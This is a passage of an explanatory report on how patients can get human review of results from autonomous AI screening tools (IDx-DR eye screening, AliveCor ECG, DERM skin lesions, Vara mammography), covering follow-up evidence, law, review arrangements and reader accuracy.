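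The difference was also only just statistically significant. The p-value was 0.048, against a conventional limit of 0.05, and would have been about 0.06 if one fewer person in the immediate group had attended. The "30% increase" cited in some accounts is the relative change from 39.6% to 51.5%. People who were told their result immediately also attended sooner, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of the field.

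*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a larger, planned trial that will randomise 2,364 people. One group will get an immediate AI result and counselling. The other will get a human-graded result and counselling by telephone, typically after two to four weeks. Because both groups are counselled, a difference in how many patients act on their results could not be explained by only one group having received counselling. The groups will still differ in whether AI or a person grades the images, and in the setting where patients get their results.

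*Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Dow, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares three screening workflows in a Stanford-affiliated programme that screened 2,243 adults. The AI system IDx-DR alone gave results within 48 hours, while human reading and a two-step hybrid of software and human reading each took up to seven days. After a positive result, 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) in the AI workflow attended the university's eye institute within 90 days, compared with 14 of 117 (12.0%) in the human workflow and 12 of 103 (11.7%) in the hybrid. The hybrid also used the software, but its patients attended no more often than those in the human workflow, which suggests that the shorter wait mattered more than the use of AI.

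But this was not a randomised trial, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The programme began in September 2019 and, according to Leigh and colleagues, used human grading for the first 18 months, which would have included the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people avoided clinics. Bhavsar, Minerd and Piri (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program [Letter]*, object that the programme included endocrinology clinics, whose patients tend to have more advanced diabetes and may get a referral whatever the test shows. The comparison also counted only visits to the university. When Dow and colleagues included visits to other ophthalmologists, follow-up in the AI group was 69.2%, so the 12.0% for the human workflow probably misses many patients who went elsewhere.

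In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues randomised 164 young people to either an AI exam during their diabetes appointment or a scripted explanation of why they should book an exam elsewhere. All 81 in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the other group. This is strong evidence that more young people get examined when the exam is offered during an appointment they are already attending.

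The ACCESS trial's figures for specialist visits are harder to interpret because they don't separate the effect of a fast result from the effect of bad news. The 64% in the AI group had just been told they had eye disease, while the 22% in the comparison group went for a routine exam with no particular reason to think they were ill. A positive result would presumably motivate people even if it arrived a week later.

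*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults, compared patients referred by a primary care provider with patients referred after an AI test. It does not measure whether patients followed up on a referral, because everyone in the analysis had already come to the hospital's eye institute, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). Of the 393 patients referred after the AI test, 64.9% were African American, compared with 44.4% of the 3,352 referred by a provider.

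More African American patients may have attended because they got their results immediately, or the clinics with cameras may have served more African American patients. Leong and colleagues still found an association after adjusting for social and clinical differences, but nobody can calculate an attendance rate without knowing how many referred patients stayed away. They call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. One of them, Michael Abramoff, is an investor in IDx-DR's maker and sits on its board. He also worked on ACCESS.

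Clinics can deliver fast results without software. In *Redesigning Clinical Pathways for Immediate Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Results* (Pedersen, Cuadros and colleagues, 2021), optometrists stood in for the AI, reading the photographs while the patient was still in the office. Staff then discussed the result and, where necessary, scheduled an appointment on the spot. Among patients who needed to see a specialist within a month, attendance was 72%, up from 35% in earlier records. The gain evidently did not require software, but the study cannot separate the effect of faster results from the effect of booking the appointment on the spot.

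The Pennsylvania records cast some doubt on whether a delay of a few days matters. When staff contacted the patient on the same or the next day, 37.6% of screenings led to a visit, compared with 35.1% when contact took 15 to 30 days. The rate fell substantially only with longer delays, to 27.3% at 31 to 60 days and 22.3% beyond 60 days. The pattern remained after Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Staff may have contacted the patients with the worst results first, which should have made quick contact look more effective than it was. Most of these patients got their results by telephone or in writing, so the records are weak evidence about the effect of giving results in person.

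### The US information-blocking rule

A US clinic that withholds results from patients until a doctor has seen them may violate federal law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. There are exceptions, including for practices that another law requires. The rule took effect in April 2021 and applies to health care providers, developers of certified health-record software and the networks that exchange records.

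In a similar example from federal guidance on the rule, a clinic delays all laboratory results so that the clinician can review them first, which is likely to count as interference. The rule does not require clinics to post every result without a request, but automatic release is a simple way to avoid complaints, and many health systems have adopted it. A clinician may withhold a result if releasing it is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, but not just because it is expected to cause distress. Some states require a delay for particular results, as Texas does for scans likely to show cancer, but an eye-screening result would not normally qualify.

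Whether an autonomous screening programme can wait to share a result depends largely on when that result is final. Under the guidance, results awaiting confirmation may not be ready to share, but they become part of the patient's accessible record if clinicians use them to make decisions. A programme therefore has a reasonable argument for waiting if a reader confirms every result before anyone acts on it. The argument is much weaker if a clinic has already referred the patient because of the software's finding.

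### Reading a result before a clinician does

Most patients seem to want their results immediately. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results Through an Online Patient Portal* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 8,139 people who had looked up results at four US academic medical centres. About 96% wanted to keep receiving results through the portal immediately, even if their clinician had not yet reviewed them. Seeing the result first made 16.5% of those with abnormal results more worried, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. Fewer than one in five people invited took part, and all respondents already used the portal, so the survey probably missed people who dislike portals.

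Patients who want a result may not understand it when they get it. In *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients' Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results* (2014), Zikmund-Fisher, Exe and Witteman showed adults a table of test results for an imaginary person with diabetes. Among participants with stronger number and reading skills, 77% could tell that a blood-sugar measure was outside the normal range, compared with 38% of those with weaker skills.

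An eye test that reports "detected" or "not detected" is easier to read than a table of numbers, but also easier to misread as a diagnosis. Neither study tested a result from software that worked alone. For most tests in the portal survey, patients could expect their clinician to look at the result later, but after an autonomous test, the clinician may have nothing to add to the reported result.

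### Holding a result, or issuing it twice

Reviewing every positive result before release would spare some patients a false alarm. In the ACCESS trial, a retina specialist also read all the photographs as a safety check. Measured against that reading, the AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that only about 10 of the 25 participants with a positive result had disease serious enough to refer. A reviewer would have corrected the result for the other 15 or so before they received it.

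The drawback of human review is that it delays the result. Suppose 100 patients test positive, 40 of them have the disease, as in ACCESS, and they attend at the rates seen in Rwanda. About 21 of the 40 would see a specialist if they heard immediately, compared with about 16 if a reviewer held the results for a few days. Review would mean that about five fewer ill patients see a specialist, but it would save about 31 healthy patients an unnecessary trip. This assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that ill and healthy patients are equally likely to attend. If the Pennsylvania pattern is a better guide, a delay of a few days would barely affect attendance.

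A clinic can try to get both benefits by issuing a provisional result at once and a reviewed one later. For a positive result, staff might say, "The software found signs of eye disease. A specialist will check your photographs by Friday. Please book an appointment now, and we will call you if you don't need it." Specialist appointments are rarely available the same day, so a review finished before the appointment need not delay care.

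The two results will sometimes conflict. If ACCESS had used this system, about 15 of the 25 participants with a positive result would have received a second message withdrawing the first. Some would be relieved, but others might wonder which reader to believe or take the next positive result less seriously. It helps to tell patients at the start that the first result may change, and to explain why if it does.

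A change from negative to positive is more dangerous, because the patient has gone home reassured and has no appointment. The clinic then has to reach that patient with the new result, and in Pennsylvania the records had no contact date for 16.6% of the screenings that called for a visit. A clinic that plans to review negative results should tell patients on the day of the screening that the result is not final and when to expect the final one. It should also make a named staff member responsible for calling anyone whose result changes.

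## How a clinician or technician can be asked to review a result

Some programmes have a person check every result, so patients don't need to ask for a review. In others, the patient has to request one and may have to pay for it. AliveCor, which makes the KardiaMobile heart recorder, has sold reviews directly to patients since 2013, and its service is a clear example of how patients can request one.

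### AliveCor's paid reviews

When AliveCor launched its review service in November 2013, US customers still needed a prescription for its ECG recorder. From the phone app, they could send a trace to a cardiac technician and get a report within 24 hours for $2 or within 30 minutes for $5. A cardiologist's reading cost $12. Comstock reported in *AliveCor adds on-demand, remote ECG interpretation* that two outside companies provided the reviews, with eCardio running the technician service and CompuMed the cardiologist service. In its announcement, AliveCor (2013) called the technician's reading a "technical review" and the cardiologist's a "more in-depth clinical review". Either the patient or the patient's doctor could order a review.

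Dave Albert, one of AliveCor's founders, told Comstock that the fee should be low enough for people to pay but high enough to discourage them from sending five recordings a day. He also expected reviews to matter more once people could buy the recorder without a prescription, because some buyers would have no cardiologist. Even people who have a doctor may not get a review from them. *AliveCor Now Offers Kardia Users TeleConnect* (2022), a post on a cardiologist's blog called The Skeptical Cardiologist, said that most physicians seemed unwilling to look at recordings their patients had made. AliveCor was then charging $25 for a cardiologist's review.

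AliveCor's *Get your EKG reviewed by a board-certified cardiologist* describes a review service that cost $39 by September 2026. The user sends a trace to a cardiologist licensed in their state, either straight after recording it or later from the app's history. The trace can be normal or abnormal, and can come from a Kardia device or an Apple Watch. AliveCor guarantees a report within 24 hours and gives the average as one hour. The user gets an email when the report is ready in the app. The service is available only in the United States and needs no appointment or subscription.

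Members of AliveCor's KardiaCare plan get four reviews a year. The company's customer support told a Best Buy shopper that the plan costs $99.99 a year, which is less than the price of three reviews bought separately.

The cardiologist can identify many more rhythms than the software. AliveCor lists software labels for two kinds of extra beat and for a "wide QRS", a sign that the electrical signal is spreading slowly through the heart's lower chambers, in addition to KardiaMobile's four basic labels. Its cardiologists look for about 20 rhythms, including atrial flutter (a fast, regular circuit in the upper chambers) and ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers that can be life-threatening). They also look for heart block, in which signals from the upper chambers reach the lower ones late or not at all.

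An app may report "tachycardia" when a user's heart races for ten minutes. The cause could be climbing a flight of stairs with a healthy heart, or it could be supraventricular tachycardia, an abnormal fast rhythm that doctors can often treat. AliveCor's support staff told another Best Buy shopper that Kardia devices do not specifically identify supraventricular tachycardia. A cardiologist often can, although a single-channel trace sometimes leaves the cause of a fast heartbeat uncertain.

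The cardiologist either confirms the software's result or provides "an additional determination", sometimes with advice on what to do next. AliveCor does not describe a further step for settling disagreements, so the user may have two conflicting results. The cardiologist's result should normally carry more weight. A user who still has doubts can take both to a doctor who knows their medical history.

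The cardiologists work for an affiliated medical group owned by physicians, not for AliveCor. Cardiac Health Medical Group's *Telehealth Informed Consent* sets out the terms. The group's reports become part of the patient's medical record. Patients who want their own doctor to have a copy must either share the report themselves or ask the group to send it, for which it may charge a reasonable fee. The group does not handle emergencies, so someone with chest pain should call 911 instead of sending a trace for review.

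AliveCor no longer appears to sell technician review in the United States, where it now lists only cardiologists for the reviews that users order themselves. Its review service in the UK and Ireland began with cardiac physiologists, who are trained to record and interpret heart traces but are not doctors (AliveCor, 2014). AliveCor's app store description, *Kardia*, still offered physiologist review in those countries in September 2024. In May 2026 the British Heart Foundation's shop page, *AliveCor KardiaMobile 6-Lead ECG Monitor*, mentioned "online clinician ECG reviews" without identifying the reviewers. The British service has probably continued, but customers should check who will read their trace before they pay.

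### What technicians and clinicians may conclude

A technician and a cardiologist who see the same thing in a trace may have to report it differently. A US technician could write, "Irregular rhythm, rate 110, no regular small wave before each beat." A cardiologist could write, "Atrial fibrillation. See your doctor this week about your risk of stroke." US states generally treat diagnosis as the practice of medicine, which requires a licence in the state where the patient is. AliveCor therefore matches users with cardiologists licensed in the user's state. Under Cardiac Health Medical Group's terms, its providers may diagnose, recommend treatment, prescribe and refer.

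The AMA's billing codes for retinal photographs reflect the same division. They use "review and report" for work by remote clinical staff and "interpretation and report" for work by a physician or other qualified professional. Trained staff can therefore grade the photographs, but a licensed professional has to take responsibility for any diagnosis. The exact limits vary by state.

British law restricts professional titles and particular acts, such as prescribing, more than diagnosis in general. What a technician may conclude therefore depends largely on their training, employer and the programme's rules. In England's eye-screening programme, trained graders who are not doctors, supervised by a clinical lead, can issue a result that leads to a referral.

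touchCARDIO describes an arrangement at Wycombe Hospital in England, where patients with occasional palpitations emailed their Kardia traces to a cardiac physiologist. Only consultant cardiologists and specialist nurses could refer patients to the clinic. The physiologist sent the findings to whoever had referred the patient, and that clinician could then combine them with the patient's history and arrange follow-up. The patient chose when to record, but a clinician had already agreed to deal with the result.

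A technician's review may be enough if the question is whether a trace is just noise or whether a photograph shows a haemorrhage. A clinician has to decide whether the patient should start treatment. A technician who disagrees with the software should also pass the recording to a clinician, because otherwise the patient has two conflicting results and nobody with the authority to choose between them.

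### Routine overread

The NHS has used routine overreads with DERM, software from Skin Analytics that checks photographs for skin cancer. DERM can clear patients without a clinician looking at the photographs, so it raises the same problem as an autonomous screening test. It is not strictly a screening test, because a family doctor has usually already referred the patient urgently with a suspicious mole or patch of skin.

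At a DERM clinic, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with a light. The software gives a suspected diagnosis. Dorset County Hospital tells patients that if the software classes a lesion as benign, a dermatologist also reviews the image as an extra safety check. Lesions it classes as suspicious also need a dermatologist, so a doctor should see every patient's photographs.

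NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that new sites consider a "second read", its term for an overread, and says they can move to autonomous use, without the second read, once there is local confidence in how the system is working. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, has a commercial interest in that move. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals would save time equal to about 900 dermatologist appointments by using DERM without a second read.

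A healthcare professional should review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin, even at experienced sites, because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin. This recommendation is in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new technologies. In May 2025, NICE recommended using DERM for three years on condition that the company collects more evidence. The guidance is now HealthTech guidance 746, and NICE's March 2026 review left the recommendations unchanged.

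Skin Analytics can automatically send these cases to a clinician, who may work for the NHS or the company. Its platform picks out patients with the two darkest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale if DERM would otherwise discharge them. They make up about 2–4% of patients. However, Skin Analytics tells hospitals that they can consider NICE's guidance "at a local level", so some hospitals may not follow it.

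NICE cites a study of two NHS trusts in which overreaders overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM had proposed. Some of these changes may have caught mistakes, and others may have kept healthy people waiting. An overreader who sees only the photographs has no more information than the software, but Dorset's reviewers also see the patient's answers to a questionnaire.

An overread can also happen after the patient has received a result. Digital Marketplace's *FibriCheck*, an entry in a UK government catalogue, describes a service that checks heart rhythm with a smartphone or watch. Users get a result immediately, and the listed features include expert review after the software's interpretation. Users therefore need to know whether the result on their screen is final.

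### Review of positive, uncertain or ungradable results

Many programmes save time by having people review only the results that seem to need it. When a hospital uses DERM autonomously, a benign result can end the urgent referral without human review. Chelsea and Westminster NHS Foundation Trust sends a letter to patients whose lesions are all benign according to DERM. In all other cases, a dermatologist reviews the images and the patient's medical history and decides what to do next.

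Skin Analytics' *DERM Patient Information Leaflet* (2026) explains that DERM does not take symptoms or medical history into account. The dermatologist can use both to correct the software's result. For example, they might discharge a patient whose lesion the software flagged, or decide that the lesion needs a biopsy because it has changed quickly.

AliveCor offers a similar service for heart traces. According to its *Automatic EKG Reviews*, the top membership, which costs $199 a year, sends abnormal results for review without the user having to ask. These include traces that the software could not classify. The user sees the software's result at once and gets the reviewer's report within a day.

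AliveCor describes this membership's reviewer as a "medical professional" on one page and as a cardiologist on another, *KardiaCare Plus*. On that second page, AliveCor also promises to review every abnormal trace automatically, but one footnote limits this to the first 20 and another to the first 30. After that, members can get unlimited reviews of abnormal traces on request.

Recordings that the AI cannot grade also need a person's attention. In Stanford's eye-screening network, the human reader may still see enough of the retina to give a result. Some lesions are unsuitable for DERM, for instance because they are under a nail, on the sole of the foot or covered by hair. These made up about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway, according to company data that NICE cites.

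None of these arrangements protects a patient the software has wrongly cleared. AliveCor's automatic service does not send normal results to a reviewer. A user who feels unwell despite a normal result must select that trace and request a review, using one of the four included in the membership or paying $39.

### A new examination

If the original recording missed the problem, the patient needs a new examination. An eye specialist can widen the pupils and look at the outer retina, and a dermatologist can feel a lesion or take a sample for the laboratory. NICE's clinical experts pointed out that a dermatologist who sees the patient can check the whole body and find other lesions, though staff shortages make this impractical to do routinely. Chelsea and Westminster tells patients that its imaging appointment covers only the lesion their family doctor identified.

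Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Dermatology Imaging Clinic* (2026) describes a clinic that combines DERM with same-day examinations. If the software does not clear the lesion, or staff cannot photograph it, the dermatology team sees the patient in person that day. A patient who needs a small procedure may be there for up to four hours, and some have to return another day for a skin sample. According to Calderdale and Huddersfield NHS Foundation Trust's *Patient information for Dermatology Services*, the appointment may be on the same day or later.

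If the new examination disagrees with the software, clinicians will usually act on the examination because it provides more information. Heart rhythm is an important exception because atrial fibrillation can come and go. A normal hospital electrocardiogram on Tuesday does not prove that Monday's recording was wrong. The cardiologist should also look at the original trace and may ask the patient to wear a recorder for several days. Diabetic damage to the retina usually lasts long enough for an examination a week later to be a fair check.

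A remote consultation involves more than a review of the result but less than an examination. Users of AliveCor's TeleConnect service can talk to a cardiologist by phone or video. The cardiologist can ask about symptoms but can see only the trace the user selects and any health details they add, according to AliveCor's *Introducing TeleConnect*. Cardiac Health Medical Group has no clinics, so if the information is too poor to use, the patient may have to see a local doctor.

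### Breast screening: Vara's system

Vara, a company in Berlin, received European certification for autonomous breast screening on 2 September 2026. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes, according to MedTech Dive. Vara's software can now report the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads each remaining mammogram, according to Vara (2026). Some of these are only unclear, so the fact that a radiologist read a mammogram does not mean the software found cancer.

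Vara uses a monitoring system, ATMON, to detect when the software may no longer be working properly at a site. ATMON sets each site's operating point, which determines how readily the software calls a mammogram normal. It then tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the health of the system and daily measures of performance. Vara says it also tracks the rates at which the site finds cancers and recalls women for further tests. If the figures move outside set limits, ATMON switches the whole site back to having radiologists read every mammogram.

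If a clinic replaces its X-ray machine and the new images look slightly different, ATMON might detect the change within days, and radiologists would then read all new mammograms. Vara does not say whether they would also review the mammograms that the software cleared before the alarm. Missed cancers may take much longer to show up in the figures, because some will be found only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

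Vara's CE mark covers organised screening and excludes women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The article also notes that Vara's main published study tested software that supported radiologists, not software that cleared mammograms alone. No screening programme has to adopt the autonomous mode, and Vara does not expect any to do so immediately.

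### Asking for a person after an all-clear

Vara has not announced a way for a woman to request a radiologist's review after its software has cleared her mammogram. The option will probably depend on the screening programme, since national guidelines govern how programmes use the software. A review should be easy to arrange, because the images are already on file and the programme still needs radiologists for other mammograms. Until a programme publishes a procedure, a woman who wants a radiologist to read her mammogram should ask before she attends. A woman with a lump or another symptom needs a diagnostic examination and should not wait for someone to reread a screening image.

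Under Skin Analytics' *Privacy Policy*, a patient who agreed to an automated decision by DERM and believes it is wrong can email the company to ask for a person to review their case. They should do so as soon as possible and before any further assessment of the lesion. A clinician will then check within one month whether DERM recommended the right action.

The NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of an urgent referral, so a month-long review could exceed that target on its own. Skin Analytics does not explain what happens if its clinician disagrees with DERM, including whether the patient automatically goes back on the urgent pathway. A patient whose mole is growing or bleeding should contact their family doctor immediately, whether or not they also ask for a review.

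Patients may not know they can ask for a review. Skin Analytics' 2026 leaflet tells those with a benign result to keep checking their skin and seek medical advice if the lesion changes, but it does not mention requesting a review. The Bradford and Calderdale leaflets do not mention this either, although both advise patients to contact their family doctor about any concerning change.

It is probably easier to ask for a human review before the test than after it. NHS England recommends that patients give informed consent before DERM analyses their images, and the experts who advised NICE expected patients to be able to accept or decline it. Some members of the public on NICE's committee worried that people cleared by AI alone would not trust the result and would go back to their family doctor. If patients did go back, a clinic would save little by refusing them a human review at the start.

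At Calderdale and Huddersfield, Skin Analytics sends the hospital the questionnaire, the images and its assessment report, and the hospital adds them to the patient's electronic record. A dermatologist can then compare the lesion with its earlier appearance. East Suffolk and North Essex NHS Foundation Trust's *Your photographs and your data* explains that if a patient withdraws consent, the trust cannot delete photographs used in a clinical decision but can hide them from view.

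### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who starts it | What the reviewer sees | Time | If the reviewer disagrees | What enters the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid review (AliveCor) | The user, for any trace | The chosen trace | Within 24 hours, one hour on average | The cardiologist adds a second finding | A report in the app and in the medical group's record |
| Review on request (DERM) | The patient, by email | DERM's results | Up to one month | Not stated | Not stated |
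| Routine overread (Dorset) | The hospital | Photographs and questionnaire | Before discharge | The patient needs further assessment | The diagnosis, in a letter |
| Automatic review of abnormal traces (AliveCor) | The app, unless the result is normal | The abnormal or unclassified trace | Within a day | The reviewer reports additional findings | A report to the user |
| Review of lesions not cleared (Chelsea and Westminster) | The hospital | Images and medical history | Varies | The dermatologist decides the next step | Images and clinical information |
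| New examination | A clinician, or a patient who books one | The patient, and any new tests | Same day to months | The new findings usually prevail | Examination notes and test results |
| Reading of mammograms not cleared (Vara) | The screening programme | The mammogram | Depends on the programme | The radiologist reports the mammogram | Depends on the programme |

### A request procedure for a clinic

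The steps below are for a clinic that offers autonomous eye screening. The time limits are suggestions. A clinic without its own reviewers would need an agreement with an outside eye service.

1. Before the test, staff explain that software will read the photographs. They tell the patient who can review the result, how long this takes and whether there is a charge. A patient who wants a human reader from the start can ask for one now.
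2. The results page gives a telephone number for requests. Patients can also ask in person or through the portal, and they do not have to give a reason. They could write, "Please have a person check the photographs from my eye test on [date]. I would like to know who looked at them and what they found."
3. The person who takes the request asks about sudden loss of sight, flashes of light, new floating spots and eye pain. Anyone with these symptoms gets an urgent examination instead of a review.
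4. Staff log the request and promise an answer within three working days. They send the reviewer the original image files, the test date and the patient's relevant medical history. They withhold the software's result until the reviewer has written down a finding, so that it cannot influence the reading.
5. A trained grader may read the photographs first. If the grader agrees with the software, the supervising clinician approves the report. If the grader disagrees or is unsure, an eye clinician reads the photographs independently.
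6. If the photographs are too poor for the reviewer, staff offer to widen the patient's pupils and take new ones, or they arrange an examination.
7. If the clinician finds disease that the software missed, staff telephone the patient the same day and book an appointment. After a positive software result, any existing appointment stands until the clinician has decided that the patient does not need it.
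8. The patient receives a short written answer with the reviewer's name and role, what they examined and whether they agree with the software. If they disagree, the answer explains why and which result the patient should follow.
9. Staff keep both results in the record, with the dates and the software version, and send a copy to the patient's family doctor. They report any suspected software error to the manufacturer.

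## When a second reader makes the result more accurate

A reviewer can correct the software's errors but can also introduce new ones by overruling correct results. Whether patients benefit depends mostly on which results the reviewer sees and whose answer is final when the reviewer and the software disagree, but also on how accurate each is. For IDx-DR, the evidence on accuracy begins with the trial that led to its authorisation in 2018.

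### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training.

The researchers compared the software with a demanding standard. Certified photographers widened each participant's pupils and took four pairs of stereoscopic photographs of each eye, covering more than twice the area that IDx-DR analyses. They also scanned the retina for swelling. Three readers at a Wisconsin reading centre that grades eye images for major drug trials graded the photographs without seeing the software's result, and the majority decided. Newer trials still use this kind of standard. Dvey-Aharon, Livne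 and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, compared AEYE-DS with a reading centre's experts in three studies with more than 1,200 patients.

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more-than-mild retinopathy. The trial's statistical model gave a sensitivity of 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. IDx-DR cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease, or 89.5%. Partway through the trial, the researchers began to look for people with high blood sugar so that they would have enough cases. They adjusted the specificity for this change, which raised the published figure to 90.7%.

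Abràmoff and colleagues say the sensitivity exceeded an endpoint of 85%. But the formal test used a lower threshold of 75%, and the confidence interval extends below 85%. Another 40 participants had no completed grading from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

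An almost identical version of the software had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed. In the trial, the reading centre could examine parts of the retina that the software could not. Abràmoff and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the trial's lower sensitivity.

### Newer results from ordinary clinics

*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Dow, Khan and colleagues, is a second paper from the Stanford-affiliated screening programme. It gives accuracy figures for IDx-DR in routine US use and lists earlier results from hospitals and clinics in Europe. Sensitivity in the European studies ranged from 65% to 100% and specificity from 67% to 94%, but the studies did not all use the same reference standard.

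At the Stanford clinics, staff did not use drops to widen patients' pupils. The software gave a result in 776 screenings, and retina specialists later examined 80 of these patients. Judged against those examinations, the software detected the disease in 21 of the 22 patients who had it (95.5%) but cleared only 35 of the 58 who did not (60.3%).

The specificity estimate is probably too low, because patients with a positive result were much more likely to have the examination. Of the 776 patients, the software flagged about 147, of whom 44 had the examination, and cleared about 629, of whom only 36 did. False alarms therefore make up a much larger share of the patients examined than of everyone screened.

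A rough correction is to assume that the examined patients were typical of everyone with the same result. About 70 of the 147 positives and 17 of the 629 negatives would then have the disease. Sensitivity would be about 80% and specificity about 89%, much closer to the 2018 trial's results. The corrected sensitivity is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed case among the 36 examined negatives. The corrected specificity is based on more data, though patients who came for an examination may have differed from those who didn't.

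The largest recent comparison is the north-east London study of eight systems, described earlier. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review of the evidence, gives a sensitivity of 94.6% for the human graders who first read the same photographs, for disease serious enough to refer. Three of the eight systems matched or beat that, but all three raised many false alarms, with specificities of 60.2%, 39.9% and 30.5%. For the more advanced grades of retinopathy, all eight systems did at least as well as the graders.

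The London comparison favours the human graders because the researchers used the programme's final grade as the correct answer, and no second grader checked most of the photographs that the first grader cleared. If the first grader missed disease, the final grade was usually "healthy", so a system that found the disease was counted as raising a false alarm.

### Human readers against the same standard

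The reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the software's, and doctors perform poorly when measured against a reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases.

In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), Lim, Regillo and colleagues compared EyeArt with ophthalmologists who examined the same patients through widened pupils. Both were again judged against the reading centre in Wisconsin. Retina specialists found 22 of 37 affected eyes, and general ophthalmologists found 35 of 170. Both groups of doctors almost never raised a false alarm. The table shows these results beside comparisons from Stanford and the UK review.

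| Study | Software: sensitivity, specificity | Human readers | Human readers: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US retina practices (Lim and colleagues) | EyeArt: 97.3%, 88.0% | Retina specialists examining the eye | 59.5%, 98.9% |
| US general eye practices (Lim and colleagues) | EyeArt: 96.5%, 86.3% | General ophthalmologists examining the eye | 20.6%, 99.8% |
| Stanford clinics (Dow and colleagues) | IDx-DR: 95.5%, 60.3% | Retina specialists reading photographs | 69.5%, 96.9% |
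| German diabetes centre (UK review) | IDx-DR: 90.2%, 83.0% | Ophthalmologists | 78.2%, 99.4% |
| Czech diabetes clinics, any retinopathy (UK review) | Aireen: 92.1%, 90.7% | Retina specialists | 82.9%, 81.2% |
| North-east London (UK review) | EyeArt: 98.2%, 60.2% | Trained first graders | 94.6%, not reported |

In most of these studies, the software found more cases and the human readers raised fewer false alarms. In the Czech study, the software did better on both measures. However, the researchers counted an answer as correct whenever the software and two groups of doctors agreed on it, and one author had received fees from a software company.

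Doctors and software disagree partly because they set different thresholds for more-than-mild disease. The grade can depend on whether a red dot is a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) or a small haemorrhage. Lim and colleagues found that the specialists' main error was grading moderate disease as mild. Photographs also tend to produce higher grades than direct examinations. Reading centres apply detailed criteria that many specialists don't use in daily practice, and the software's makers tested it against those criteria. A specialist who disagrees with the software may therefore have seen the same dot and thought it unimportant.

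The missed cases support this explanation for the retina specialists, because none of the 15 eyes they missed had sight-threatening retinopathy. It fits the general ophthalmologists less well, since 26 of the 134 eyes they missed did have it. Two centres accounted for 90 of those 134 eyes, so the 20.6% may reflect a few doctors more than general ophthalmologists as a whole. Some of the researchers worked for Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt.

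The London graders were not necessarily doctors, but they read retinal photographs professionally, under quality control. Their 94.6% came from a more favourable comparison, so nobody can rank them directly against the American specialists. Still, it seems wise to consider a reviewer's experience with screening photographs as well as their job title.

### What two readers achieve together

The effect of a second reader follows from a few formulas. The one for positive predictive value appeared earlier. With *s* for a test's sensitivity, *q* for its specificity and *p* for the share of people tested who have the disease, the matching formula for negative results is

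negative predictive value = *q* × (1 − *p*) / [*q* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*) × *p*].

Let the software have sensitivity *s*₁ and specificity *q*₁, and the reviewer *s*₂ and *q*₂. Assume for the moment that their errors are independent, so the reviewer is just as likely to spot disease the software missed as disease it found. The programme can treat a patient as positive if either reader flags disease, or only if both do.

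| Rule | Combined sensitivity | Combined specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) | *q*₁ × *q*₂ |
| Both must flag | *s*₁ × *s*₂ | 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) |

Under "either flags", the programme misses a case only if both readers miss it, but a healthy patient needs two correct readings to get an all-clear. Requiring both readers to flag reduces false alarms, but the programme then misses any case that either reader misses. Neither rule improves both sensitivity and specificity.

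Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people with gradable photographs, 1,000 of whom have more-than-mild retinopathy, using software as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial. The software flags 872 of the 1,000 and misses 128. It also flags 837 of the 9,000 people without the disease. In total, it gives 1,709 positive results, of which 51% are correct, and 8,291 negative results, which include the 128 missed cases.

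The reviewer in this example has an assumed sensitivity of 80% and an assumed specificity of 95%. Both figures are within the range of the human readers in the table above.

| Arrangement | Readings by people | Cases found, of 1,000 | False alarms | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 872 | 837 | 51.0% | 98.5% |
| Person reads negatives; either can flag | 8,291 | 974 | 1,245 | 43.9% | 99.7% |
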